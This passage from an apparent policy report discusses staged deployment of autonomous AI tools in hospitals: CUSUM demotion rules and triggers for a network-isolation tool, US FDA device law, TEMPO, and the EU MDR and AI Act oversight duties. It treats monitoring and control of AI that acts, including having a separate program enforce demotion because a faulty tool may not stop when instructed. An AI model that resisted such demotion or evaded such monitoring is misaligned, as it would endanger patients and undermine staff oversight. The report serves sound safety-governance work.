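Once the tool acts alone, the hospital needs a way to notice a gradual decline. The overall failure rate reacts slowly because thousands of old successes outweigh a bad month. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) reacts faster because old successes don't keep offsetting new failures. ClinGuard uses one to detect persistent departures from a unit's normal results.

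For the network tool, staff start the count at zero. They add 250 for each wrong action and subtract 1 for each correct one, but never let the count fall below zero. If the count reaches 300 or more, the tool returns to approval mode.

| Checked actions | Result | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–400 | All correct | 0 |
| 401 | Wrong | 250 |
| 402–561 | All correct | 90 |
| 562 | Wrong | 340: demote |

A tool is demoted if a failure occurs within about 200 actions of the previous one. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, this rule demotes the tool needlessly about once in 6,500 actions, or less than once in 21 months. If the rate rises to 1 in 100, demotion takes about 215 actions on average, or three weeks.

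Those figures assume that an analyst checks every action. If analysts check only a random quarter of the actions, detection takes about twelve weeks, and the tool makes around nine wrong actions in that time instead of two. The hospital could check every action for the first two months after promotion and a random quarter of them after that, returning to full checks whenever the count is above zero.

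Some events are too serious for a count. The demotion rule should therefore have several triggers:

- If the tool acts on a device attached to a patient or goes outside its operating limits, it returns to monitor-only mode at once.
- If the running count reaches 300, the tool returns to approval mode.
- If the vendor changes the version, or the tool loses its device inventory for more than an hour, it returns to approval mode.
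- Any security analyst or nurse in charge on duty can return it to approval mode without asking permission.

The separate program that holds the password for the switches should carry out the demotion, because a faulty tool may not stop when instructed. Only promotion needs a signature, since a needless demotion usually wastes some staff time, while a late one can harm patients.

The exception is an attack in progress, when requiring approval for every action again could let an infection spread. The on-call security manager could keep automatic action running on office computers for up to four hours after the running count triggers demotion, provided they give a written reason. That power should not apply after the tool has touched a patient's device.

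When the running count triggers a demotion, an engineer looks for the cause and tests any fix on stored cases, including the ones that went wrong. To return to automatic action, the tool then repeats the promotion test from zero, because its old score applies to the software before the fix. If the tool went back to monitor-only mode, it must also complete a new four-week silent trial before repeating the test. After a second demotion within a year, the hospital's patient-safety committee decides whether to keep the tool.

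After a routine update, a tool should need only a shorter test to return to its earlier stage, or a tool with monthly updates would never leave approval mode. Wu and colleagues propose replaying stored cases through each change to the checking rules and examining the decisions that differ. They require a named person to approve any action that the old rules would have blocked. The hospital could do the same for a minor update to the network tool, then run the tool in approval mode for a week. It could keep the full test for updates that change many decisions. It must also keep enough analysts on the rota to handle ten incidents a day by hand, since the tool could be demoted on any night.

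## Medical-device regulation in the United States

A hospital can switch the network tool to automatic action on its own authority, because US law does not normally treat network-security software as a medical device. The maker of a tool that adjusts insulin needs the FDA's permission to sell it, and probably needs permission again before the tool may act without human approval. Whether a product counts as a medical device depends much more on what its maker intends it to do than on how much harm it could cause, so software that can disconnect every pump in a hospital may face no device review.

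### Intended use

Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes the federal definition of a device, which covers products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the body's structure or functions. The definition also covers the components and accessories of other devices. Software alone can meet the definition.

The FDA infers a maker's intention from the product's labels, advertising, design and circumstances of sale. A disclaimer therefore gives little protection to software that plainly treats patients. The US health-law firm Hall Render, in *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), advises companies to consider the software's stated purpose, what it will realistically produce, and whether it directs or takes action. Using AI does not by itself make a product a device.

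The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most Class I devices go on sale without review. Most Class II devices need clearance, which the maker usually gets by showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III devices need approval, generally with clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take a separate route called De Novo.

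### The exclusions for administrative and advisory software

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device. One exclusion covers administrative support of a health facility, such as billing, appointment schedules, admissions and inventory. A tool that reorders stock for the hospital pharmacy fits this exclusion even if it places the orders without approval. If the same tool replaced a patient's drug with another because the first had run out, it would be making a treatment decision, and the exclusion would not cover that function. The FDA judges a product function by function, so one program can have some functions that are excluded and others that are not.

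The exclusion for decision support is narrower. The software must meet four criteria, and Frier Levitt, a US law firm, stresses that it must meet all of them:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or advises a health professional on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
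4. The professional can independently review the basis for its advice, and the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on that advice.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 to replace a 2022 version, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version, including the chair of the Senate health committee, had argued that some of its conditions had no basis in the statute. The FDA could relax its interpretation in the revision, but only Congress can change the criteria.

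A tool that acts on a patient's treatment fails the exclusion's third and fourth criteria. When it sends a new dose straight to a pump, no professional receives any advice. A notice sent afterwards lets a nurse reverse the dose, but the nurse could not review the reasons before the tool decided. Greater accuracy or tighter operating limits would not qualify the tool for the exclusion, because it would still act before a professional had made a judgement.

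Approval mode can qualify if the request gives the reviewer enough information to form an independent view. A request that shows only a proposed dose and a confidence score would probably fail. The criterion concerns the maker's intention, so one doctor's careless approvals would not make the software a device. But a maker that advertised three-second approvals would struggle to show that it intended reviewers to judge each request independently.

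Congress also allowed the FDA to bring an excluded decision-support function back under device law if it finds the function reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The agency must first give notice and take comments. It has no such power over administrative software.

### Four tools sorted

| Tool | When a person approves each action | When the tool acts alone |
|---|---|---|
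| Network isolation | Not a device | Not a device, if it acts only on the network |
| Ventilation control | Not a device | Not a device, unless the maker sells it for a medical purpose |
| Prescription renewal | Possibly excluded as decision support | Probably a device |
| Insulin dosing from a glucose sensor | Device | Device |

The maker of the network tool intends it to protect computers, so the tool does not meet the definition of a device and needs no exclusion. If a pump maker built the same software into its pump, however, the software would become a component of a device. An AI agent's function may also be a device if it controls another medical device or takes clinically significant action, as the FDA suggests, according to Hall Render. Blocking a pump's traffic at a network switch does not change what the pump delivers, but ordering the pump to stop would. A hospital can keep the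 tool well away from such functions by letting it send commands to switches but never to pumps.

Ordinary building ventilation is not a device either, although a ventilation fault in an operating theatre can infect a patient. But the FDA regulates air cleaners that remove particles for medical purposes as Class II devices. A company that sells fan-control software to save energy is in a different legal position from one that sells the same software to prevent infections in transplant patients.

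The insulin tool fails the first criterion because it analyses a sensor's signal. It would therefore be a device even if it only advised a doctor or if a nurse approved each dose.

Prescription renewal is the hardest of the four to classify. A tool that reads a patient's record and advises a doctor might meet all four criteria. Doctronic's system in Utah also questions patients directly, and CITI Program, a US training organisation, says software for patients generally counts as a device. In the first phase of the Utah pilot, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, so the company can at least argue that the software supports a professional. In the second phase, doctors review renewals afterwards, which leaves little of that argument, so the software could become a device without any change to its code.

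### What a tool outside device law must still respect

Device makers test their products in particular configurations. Installing security software on a scanner's own computer may slow the scanner or stop it from working, and the maker's test results no longer apply. The hospital should get the maker's agreement first. Monitoring the scanner's traffic from a network switch avoids the problem because it changes nothing on the scanner.

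The FDA holds device makers responsible for validating changes to their software, including security patches, most of which need no new FDA review. Since 2023, makers seeking authorisation for a connected device have had to give the FDA a plan for handling security weaknesses and a list of the device's software components. A hospital can ask for the same list, which would help its security team learn which pumps share a weakness. The team could then use that information to set the network tool's operating limits.

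Federal rules also require hospitals to report to both the FDA and the manufacturer, within ten working days, any death that a device may have caused or contributed to. Hospitals must report serious injuries to the manufacturer. Reportable harm includes harm from user error as well as malfunction. If the network tool disconnects a pump and a nurse misses an alarm, the hospital may have to file a report about the pump, even though the tool itself is not a medical device. The tool's log should therefore record exactly when it cut the connection and when someone restored it.

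Ventilation has separate rules. Hospitals that treat Medicare patients must meet federal building standards, and engineering codes set air pressure and flow for operating theatres. A ventilation tool's limits need to fall within those values. For networks, the international standard IEC 80001-1 describes how a hospital can manage the risks of connecting medical devices to its computer systems. The standard is voluntary, but it covers much of what device law leaves out, because hospitals that follow it must weigh patient safety together with security before changing the network.

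### Federal and state authority over prescribing

States license doctors and pharmacists, and the FDA regulates products, so software that prescribes drugs falls under both state and federal regulation. Federal law lets a pharmacist dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner licensed by law to administer it, and who is licensed depends mostly on state law. Utah therefore has considerable power to let software take part in prescription renewals, but a state waiver cannot exclude software from the federal definition of a medical device.

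The FDA has reportedly decided not to intervene in the Utah pilot. This leaves the legal question open, because an agency can decline to act for many reasons, including a staff shortage or a wish to see the results, and can later reverse that decision. The decision also gives little protection to a company that copies the design in another state.

Under the Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, an AI system could count as a prescribing practitioner only if the state authorised it and the FDA had cleared or approved it. Doctronic would then need FDA clearance or approval in addition to Utah's waiver.

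### What the FDA expects of closed-loop devices

In September 2023 the FDA issued guidance on closed-loop devices, such as systems that adjust anaesthetics, fluids or oxygen automatically. Like other FDA guidance, it contains recommendations, and a manufacturer may use another method that complies with the law.

The guidance pays close attention to differences between patients. Suppose a controller adjusts a blood-pressure drug in steps. Let *e* be the gap between the patient's pressure and the target, *k* the share of the gap that the controller tries to close at each step, and *s* the patient's sensitivity to the drug compared with the average. Ignoring delays, the gap after the next step is

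(1 − *k* × *s*) × *e*.

With *k* at 0.5 and an average patient (*s* = 1), a pressure gap of 10 units shrinks to 5 and then to 2.5. In a patient five times as sensitive (*s* = 5), pressure that is 10 units too low becomes 15 too high after one step and 22.5 too low after the next. The swings grow whenever *k* × *s* is more than 2. They occur without any software fault, and a test on average patients would not reveal the danger. Delays in the sensor or the drug's effect make such swings more likely.

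The FDA recommends that makers test a device's controller across the range of patients it may treat, using computer models, bench tests with the real hardware and, where needed, animal or clinical studies. Makers who use a computer model of the patient need evidence that it behaves like real patients. The FDA also wants makers to consider what happens when a sensor drifts, drops out or reports a false value, and to give the device a fallback mode, such as a fixed delivery rate with an alarm. It also asks them to study how clinicians use the device, because clinicians may trust the automation too much, lose track of the patient's condition or lose the skill to take over.

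The FDA also sets special requirements for interoperable insulin-dosing controllers, which are Class II devices that work with pumps and sensors from different makers. These include clinical data, a study of how people use the product, and evidence that treatment stays safe when the controller loses contact with the pump or sensor.

Guidance on closed-loop medical devices does not apply to the network tool, but a hospital could borrow from it. The engineers could test how the tool responds to losing the device inventory, the way closed-loop devices are tested for a failed sensor.

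### Change control plans

A manufacturer must normally file a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in its intended use. A company that often retrains its model could spend much of its time waiting for reviews. A change control plan lets the FDA review certain future changes in advance.

Suppose an insulin-pump maker wants to retrain its glucose forecast every year. The plan first describes the change, for example new training data with the same inputs and the same group of patients. It then sets out where the data will come from, how engineers will keep test patients separate from training patients, what results a new version must achieve, and how the company will release it and inform users. Finally, it assesses the risks, such as a version that improves forecasts for adults but worsens them for children,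 and explains how the tests would catch them. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can use the plan to release only versions that pass.

The first such plans appeared in 2020, before Congress had authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress authorised them in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance on plans for AI devices two years later. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed guidance on plans for all devices for completion.

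In most cases, a predetermined change control plan probably cannot cover a device's move from requiring human approval to acting automatically. The FDA recommends that changes under such a plan keep the device within its intended use. Its guidance has no specific rule for removing human approval, so a manufacturer has to apply that general test.

The maker's best argument is that the tool's purpose has not changed, since it still controls glucose in the same adults. A plan could also state exactly what evidence would justify the step, such as a thousand consecutive proposals with no more than a set number of errors. The step would then be as measurable as a retrained forecast.

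Besides changing performance, removing the reviewer introduces hazards that the approval version did not have, such as a wrong dose that nobody sees in time. Results from the approval version come from the tool and its reviewers together, so they can overstate how safe the tool would be alone. In a 2019 discussion paper on AI software, the FDA treated a move from aiding a diagnosis to making a definitive one as a change in intended use, and moving from proposing a dose to delivering it is at least as large a step.

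The history of insulin pumps fits this reading, because the FDA reviewed each step towards automatic dosing separately. But most of those reviews came before Congress authorised change control plans, so they are weak evidence of what a plan could include today.

A maker could more simply seek authorisation for both approval mode and automatic action at the start. The instructions could then allow automatic action only after a hospital has completed a set period in approval mode. Turning it on would be an authorised use of the device, not a change to it. But the FDA would need evidence for automatic action before the first sale, so the maker could not use early customers' approval logs as that evidence. A predetermined change control plan seems better suited to smaller steps within automatic action, such as raising the largest permitted correction from two units of insulin to three after specified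 tests.

Going back a stage is easier, but it sometimes has to be reported. If a manufacturer switches off the automatic mode at every hospital to reduce a risk to health, federal rules treat this as a correction, and the manufacturer has ten working days to report it. A hospital that stops using the automatic mode on its own wards does not have to file such a report unless a patient was harmed.

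### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

Software built on language models is hard to regulate under this system because it accepts open-ended questions, can answer the same question differently on different days, and may change when another company updates the underlying model. On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on such devices, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The paper is not guidance, even in draft. The FDA says on its web page that the paper proposes no policy changes, sets no expectations for future submissions, and does not address whether the law allows the approaches it discusses.

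*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) considers placing each function on a chart with two axes. The first axis is what the function does, and it has four levels: providing information that does not direct action, providing information that does, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The second axis is the severity of the harm if someone relies on a wrong output.

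Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone on poison ivy is low risk, while advice on changing a background insulin dose is high risk, even though it is only information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, so a function that takes action is not automatically in the top risk category.

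A conversation can also move along the first axis, beginning with general facts and ending with an instruction. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make the instruction less directive. The FDA is considering whether software for patients carries more risk because patients are less able to check it. Sending people to emergency care unnecessarily counts as an error, as does failing to send people who need it.

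Bounded automatic action has no obvious place on the chart. A nurse who is notified of an action and can reverse it is supervising in some sense, but much less than a nurse in approval mode. If both belong to the same level, the chart does not show the difference that matters most for staged deployment. If notification counted as full autonomy, makers would have less reason to build good notices and quick reversal.

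### Evidence before launch, and less of it

The FDA models its approach to evidence before sale on how doctors qualify. A device would first undergo standard tests of safety, clinical skill and performance across different conditions, covering the finished product and not just the language model inside it. Agents would undergo additional tests, including one that checks whether they stop for human review before an irreversible action. Clinical confirmation would follow, in one of five forms that Innolitics lists in order of increasing rigour. The last column of this table applies these forms to tools that act.

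| Form | What happens | What it can miss in a tool that acts |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device runs on past patients' data | Late or missing live data |
| Shadow deployment | It runs in a live workflow with its outputs hidden | The effects of its actions and how staff respond |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors interact with it | Behaviour that the script did not include |
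| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge its output on real cases | Mistakes that the clinicians would also make |
| Prospective study | Researchers follow its use in patients, sometimes in a randomised trial | Rare harms |

The FDA says a prospective study might not be necessary in every case. For software that advises, shadow deployment with expert review could be enough. For a tool that changes treatment by itself, the first four forms measure little of its effect on the patient, so they probably wouldn't be enough unless the possible harm is small.

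Answers to some of the paper's open questions would help with that judgement. According to Wilson Sonsini, a US law firm, the FDA asks whether makers should sometimes compare a device with the care patients would get without it, such as a delayed specialist visit or no treatment. A maker of blood-pressure software could then compare its product with no treatment, since many patients now go untreated. The FDA also notes that it may be right to evaluate the person and the AI together, which is clearly correct for approval mode.

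The most contested question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before launch in return for more monitoring afterward. Makers might repeat the standard tests on a schedule, have independent clinicians review samples of real cases, and watch for drift. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the monitoring and how to evaluate those systems.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies prepare FDA submissions, strongly favours the exchange. It argues that a study before launch tests one version on one group of patients, can bankrupt a small company, and misses failures that appear only in use. These weaknesses are real, and the Toronto kidney model illustrates the last. But monitoring finds a failure only after it has affected patients. If a device makes a harmful error once in 1,000 uses and clinicians review a random 1% of cases, it will have made 100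 such errors, on average, by the time the first appears in the sample. That may be acceptable when the error is a needless reminder to book a blood test, but not when it is a wrong dose of a clot-dissolving drug.

Monitoring is therefore a better substitute for early evidence where errors are mild, visible and reversible. Earlier FDA guidance already allowed data from after launch to fill some gaps in the evidence of effectiveness, but in the experience of Lenz, a device-regulation specialist, the agency has been reluctant to accept that substitution.

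Updates are another difficulty because the company that supplies the underlying language model may change it without the device maker's involvement. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering a range of controls, from a record in the maker's own quality system to authorisation before the change. A change control plan is one option, but Hall Render points out that such plans specify changes in advance, which is difficult when another company decides what will change. Makers could at least contract for notice of updates and keep using a fixed version until they have tested the next.

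The FDA also suggests that model suppliers could file confidential information about their models with the agency. Device makers could refer to a file without seeing it. Filing this information would not authorise the model for any medical use, and device makers would still have to prove that their own products work.

### How doctors, providers and industry replied

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of their tools because developers are best equipped to evaluate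 them.

The provider groups are right that the maker should test the model itself, since a hospital usually cannot inspect it. Their argument is weaker for errors caused by local conditions. A maker cannot know that one ward's blood-pressure readings arrive two hours late unless the hospital tells it, so the hospital has to keep some duty to check and report.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the chart's two axes in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a device on them. It opposes the FDA using the chart as an unofficial classification system, and fears that a small difference in how a device is described could greatly change how it is regulated. It also asks for examples of when shadow deployment gives sufficiently reliable evidence.

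The concern about classification has some basis. Wilson Sonsini notes that the chart does not determine whether software is a device or which class it belongs to, but expects it to reflect the FDA's thinking on classification and on where the agency might choose not to enforce its rules. Covington says the FDA has not explained how the chart relates to Classes I to III. More examples would help, and bounded automatic action would be a good one to include.

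The same groups had disagreed about monitoring before the paper appeared. MedTech Dive reported that when the FDA asked how to track AI devices in use, patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the monitoring, and device companies wanted no new requirements. Requiring less evidence before launch in exchange for more monitoring afterward works only if someone agrees to do the monitoring, so companies cannot easily ask for lighter review while resisting new monitoring requirements.

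### UpDoc and the TEMPO pilot

While the policy is unsettled, individual decisions show what the FDA will accept. On 23 December 2025, it cleared UpDoc (K253281). Innolitics presents the clearance as proof that a narrow language-model function under a clinician's supervision can pass the ordinary route for Class II devices. According to Innolitics, the language model handles the conversation, while a fixed protocol of rules that engineers can read and test determines the medical content.

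That design resembles the separate checking program that enforces a response tool's limits, and it makes the FDA's task much easier. Because of that design, the clearance provides little evidence about a language model that chooses treatments itself. MedTech Dive wrote in 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, which seems to conflict with Innolitics' account. The two may be counting differently, since a cleared product may not be on sale and a reporter could regard UpDoc's fixed protocol as the regulated part.

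The FDA is also letting some makers supply devices before it has authorised them. It announced the programme, called TEMPO, on 5 December 2025, according to Jones Day's *FDA Drives Digital Health Forward With Pilot Program for Chronic Condition Devices*. TEMPO is open to digital health devices in general, though reports have linked it with generative AI. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* sets out the terms. A selected maker may offer its device within a Medicare payment programme for chronic conditions, and the FDA agrees not to enforce certain requirements, such as authorisation before sale. The maker collects data on how patients fare and should eventually apply for authorisation. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten makers in each of four clinical areas, and excludes devices that could pose a serious risk.

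The glucose-sensor company Dexcom became the first participant in the FDA's TEMPO pilot in July 2026. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not evaluated the effectiveness of selected devices for their uses in the pilot. Cadence, whose product helps doctors and nurses adjust blood-pressure drugs, joined in August. Innolitics' *Cadence Enters TEMPO* (2026) contrasts Cadence's software with Dexcom's, which flags patterns for clinicians to consider. MedTech Dive reported that the mental-health companies Limbic and Sondermind brought the total to four. Cadence's and Limbic's products use generative AI, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*.

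TEMPO already makes the exchange that the discussion paper only raises as a question, but on a small scale and for devices whose errors should be mild. Its terms are also clearer than in Utah, where the FDA has been silent, because participants know which rules the agency will not enforce, in which setting, and what data they must return. The devices must work alongside treatment that a clinician supervises, so good results would support wider use of advisory software but would not show that the same software can safely change a prescription by itself.

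The FDA's priorities for the next twelve months, published on 1 October 2026, include final guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use and a first draft of guidance on generative AI (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Covington warns that formal policy on generative AI could be months or years away, since the FDA's 2019 paper on AI devices led to an action plan in 2021 and to its main guidance only years after that. Meanwhile, makers can request written feedback from the FDA on a planned submission. A maker that hopes to remove human approval later should ask about it before designing its first clinical study, because the answer determines which mode the study needs to test.

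## Medical-device and AI law in the European Union and the United Kingdom

A company that sells an insulin-dosing tool in the European Union must already satisfy the Medical Device Regulation. From August 2028 it must also satisfy the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. As in the United States, a product's legal status depends mainly on the purpose its maker gives it, so neither law imposes many requirements on the network tool. Unlike the US rules, the European rules put closed-loop devices in the highest risk class and impose duties on hospitals.

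### Device classes for software and closed-loop treatment

The Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in order of increasing risk. Under Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally Class IIa. It moves to Class IIb if the decision could lead to surgery or a serious decline in someone's health, and to Class III if it could lead to death or irreversible harm. Rule 22 puts devices in Class III if they treat the patient and have a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines that treatment. Closed-loop systems are an example given in the rule. The FDA, by contrast, puts interoperable insulin-dosing controllers in Class II.

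Every class requires a clinical evaluation. Above Class I, the maker generally also needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to check products.

| Class | Who checks the device before sale |
|---|---|
| I | Usually the maker alone, which declares that the device complies |
| IIa | A notified body, which audits the maker's quality system and reviews the files of sample devices from each broad category |
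| IIb | A notified body, which does the same for each narrower group of similar devices |
| III | A notified body, which reviews the file of every device; the maker must usually run a clinical investigation |

Rule 11 classifies software by how much harm a decision could do, regardless of who makes it. Software that advises a doctor to renew a blood-pressure drug could therefore be in the same class as software that renews it without a doctor. Rule 22 does depend on autonomy. If a nurse approves each insulin dose, the maker can argue that the nurse determines the treatment and that Rule 22 does not apply. The maker can no longer argue this once the approval step is removed. However, the tool may already be in Class III under Rule 11, because a wrong dose of insulin can kill and the strictest applicable rule decides the class.

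Even if the device's class stays the same, the maker of a high-risk device needs the notified body's approval for a change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. Removing the reviewer would almost certainly be such a change. Anyone who changes a device's intended purpose, including a hospital, takes on the maker's legal obligations. A hospital would probably be changing the intended purpose if it wrote a script to accept every proposal from a dosing tool meant to act only with approval.

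### Tools that hospitals build themselves

Under Article 5(5) of the regulation, a hospital may build a device for its own patients without involving a notified body. The device must still meet the relevant safety and performance requirements. The hospital must work under a suitable quality management system, document the device's design and performance, publish a declaration about it, and review experience from its clinical use. The hospital may not transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.

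The hardest condition to meet requires the hospital to show that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance. A hospital could perhaps show this for a dosing tool for premature babies, but could hardly do so for one that copies a commercial insulin system. The ban on transfers also prevents a hospital from passing its tool to a smaller hospital nearby, although smaller hospitals are the least able to build their own.

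These conditions do not mention autonomy. A hospital can move its own tool from needing human approval to acting automatically without asking a notified body, provided it updates its documentation and the tool still meets the safety requirements. It therefore has more freedom than a company with the same software and faces less outside scrutiny at the step where a mistake could do the most harm.

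### Two routes to high-risk status

The AI Act reserves its main duties for high-risk systems. In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which describe two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. The first covers AI that is itself a product under listed EU safety laws, or a safety component of such a product, if the product needs an outside conformity assessment. The second covers AI intended for uses on a fixed list. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* notes that the draft does not specify types of device.

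Most medical software becomes high-risk through the product route. A dosing tool in Class IIa or above qualifies because it needs assessment by a notified body. Software in Class I generally does not qualify. A tool that a hospital builds under Article 5(5) does not need this assessment either, so on a plain reading it does not qualify.

A component counts as a safety component if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure could endanger any of these, whatever the maker intended. The European Commission gives the example of software that makes a gas boiler burn fuel more efficiently. Although the software's purpose is not safety, it is a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide.

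For the listed uses, keeping a person involved does not lower the risk class. The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change what a system is for. A maker can claim an exemption if the system only does narrow or preparatory tasks, but not just by adding an approval step. The Commission's draft also treats several programs, including linked AI agents, as one system if they work together towards a high-risk purpose, so a maker could not avoid the high-risk class by putting detection in one program and action in another.

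This approach helps staged deployment because a maker has to meet the high-risk requirements before the first sale, even if the tool will start in approval mode. The maker therefore cannot put off the safety work until customers want automatic action. But the classification gives a maker no reward for starting cautiously.

### What the cybersecurity exclusion means for the network tool

The fixed list includes safety components in critical infrastructure. Recital 55, an explanatory passage in the act, names critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not hospitals (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 55*). It adds that components intended only for cybersecurity "should not qualify as safety components" (copy published by the German data-protection firm DATUREX).

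The network tool is therefore outside this route for two separate reasons. Its ability to act does not change this, since the European Commission's examples of excluded tools include a decoy system that identifies and neutralises attacks in real time. The draft also limits the infrastructure category to organisations that a member state has designated as critical. A member state can designate a hospital under the separate law on critical entities, but that would not add health care to the AI Act's list.

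The product route has no such exclusion. In a footnote to its draft, the European Commission says that recital 55 excludes cybersecurity components only in the context of critical infrastructure. A cybersecurity component of a medical device can still be a safety component if its failure could endanger someone. The draft counts false positives as failures and preventing a protective response as endangerment. If software wrongly cut a pump's link to its remote alarms, that would be both a failure and an endangerment under the draft.

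The result depends on who sells the software and as part of what:

| How the hospital gets the software | Likely status under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A security company sells it separately, and it sends commands only to network switches | Not high-risk |
| A pump maker supplies it as an add-on that forms part of the pump | High-risk if its failure could endanger patients and the pump needs a notified body |
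| A pump maker builds it into the pump | The same |

A system classed as high-risk in one hospital and an ordinary program in another could thus make the same wrong disconnection. The distinction makes sense for product law, because a notified body can examine a pump but not every network it might join. But it leaves the hospital to deal with how the device and the network interact.

Other laws cover part of the gap. Under the NIS2 directive, larger hospitals must manage cyber risks, plan for continuity of care and report significant incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software products and will cover most commercial network tools. Neither law requires anyone to test whether a mistaken disconnection would harm a patient. A hospital could add that test to its purchase contract, along with any of the AI Act's high-risk requirements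 it finds useful.

### Human oversight and the hospital's own duties

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the setting and the system's level of autonomy. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system safely.

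Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve each action in advance. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, it generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for medical treatment, so automatic action within set limits can comply. But being able to reverse an output is little help once insulin is in a patient's blood, so the maker of a dosing tool has to rely more on dose limits and a safe stop.

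Article 26 gives duties to deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. A hospital must follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and representative. It must monitor the system, suspend its use if the system may present a risk, report serious incidents, and keep the automatic logs for at least six months. It must also tell staff before introducing the system into their workplace.

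These duties match several safeguards that staged deployment needs. A night analyst who can see the tool's actions but has no power to stop it would not satisfy the requirement for authority. The duty on input data supports site-specific validation, although Article 26 does not specify how much testing is enough. It also does not require a hospital to measure whether its reviewers catch errors, and experiments with planted errors suggest that training alone does not ensure that they do.

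European data-protection law distinguishes more sharply between approval and automatic action. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, with stricter conditions for health data. A tool that refused or renewed prescriptions on its own could fall under it. Regulators have advised that a decision is still solely automated if a person routinely applies the computer's result without any real influence on it. Decisions made in approval mode could therefore legally count as automated if the reviewer is careless.

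### Whether a silent trial is use or testing

Article 2(8) of the AI Act, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. Running a tool on last year's records is therefore exempt. A silent trial is harder to classify because it uses live data but has no effect on care.

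The EU AI Act defines putting into service as supplying a system for first use for its intended purpose. A dosing tool in a silent trial cannot dose patients, so it is not yet serving that purpose, and if the product is not yet on sale, the trial looks more like real-world testing. Under Article 60, the maker must submit a plan for such testing to the authorities and register the test, which may last up to six months and can be extended once by another six. Participants must give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's output.

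Article 60 originally covered only the fixed list of uses. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended it to products such as medical devices. Other laws on testing still apply, so a silent trial that assesses a device's safety or performance in patients may also count as a clinical investigation under device law.

Two questions remain open. The first is whether patients whose records pass through a silent tool are participants who must consent. If they are, excluding those who don't consent would make the results less representative. The second is how the law applies when a hospital buys a certified tool and runs it silently first. The maker has already put the product on the market, so the exemption for early testing no longer applies, and the hospital is arguably using the tool under its own authority. The hospital would be prudent to treat Article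 26 as applying from the first day of the trial. A good silent trial already includes most of the article's duties, such as monitoring and keeping logs.

### The law as it stood in December 2026

The change to Article 60 was part of the digital omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act that mainly postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Parliament adopted the package on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). It became law on 8 July and entered into force on 27 July.

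| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for the fixed list of uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
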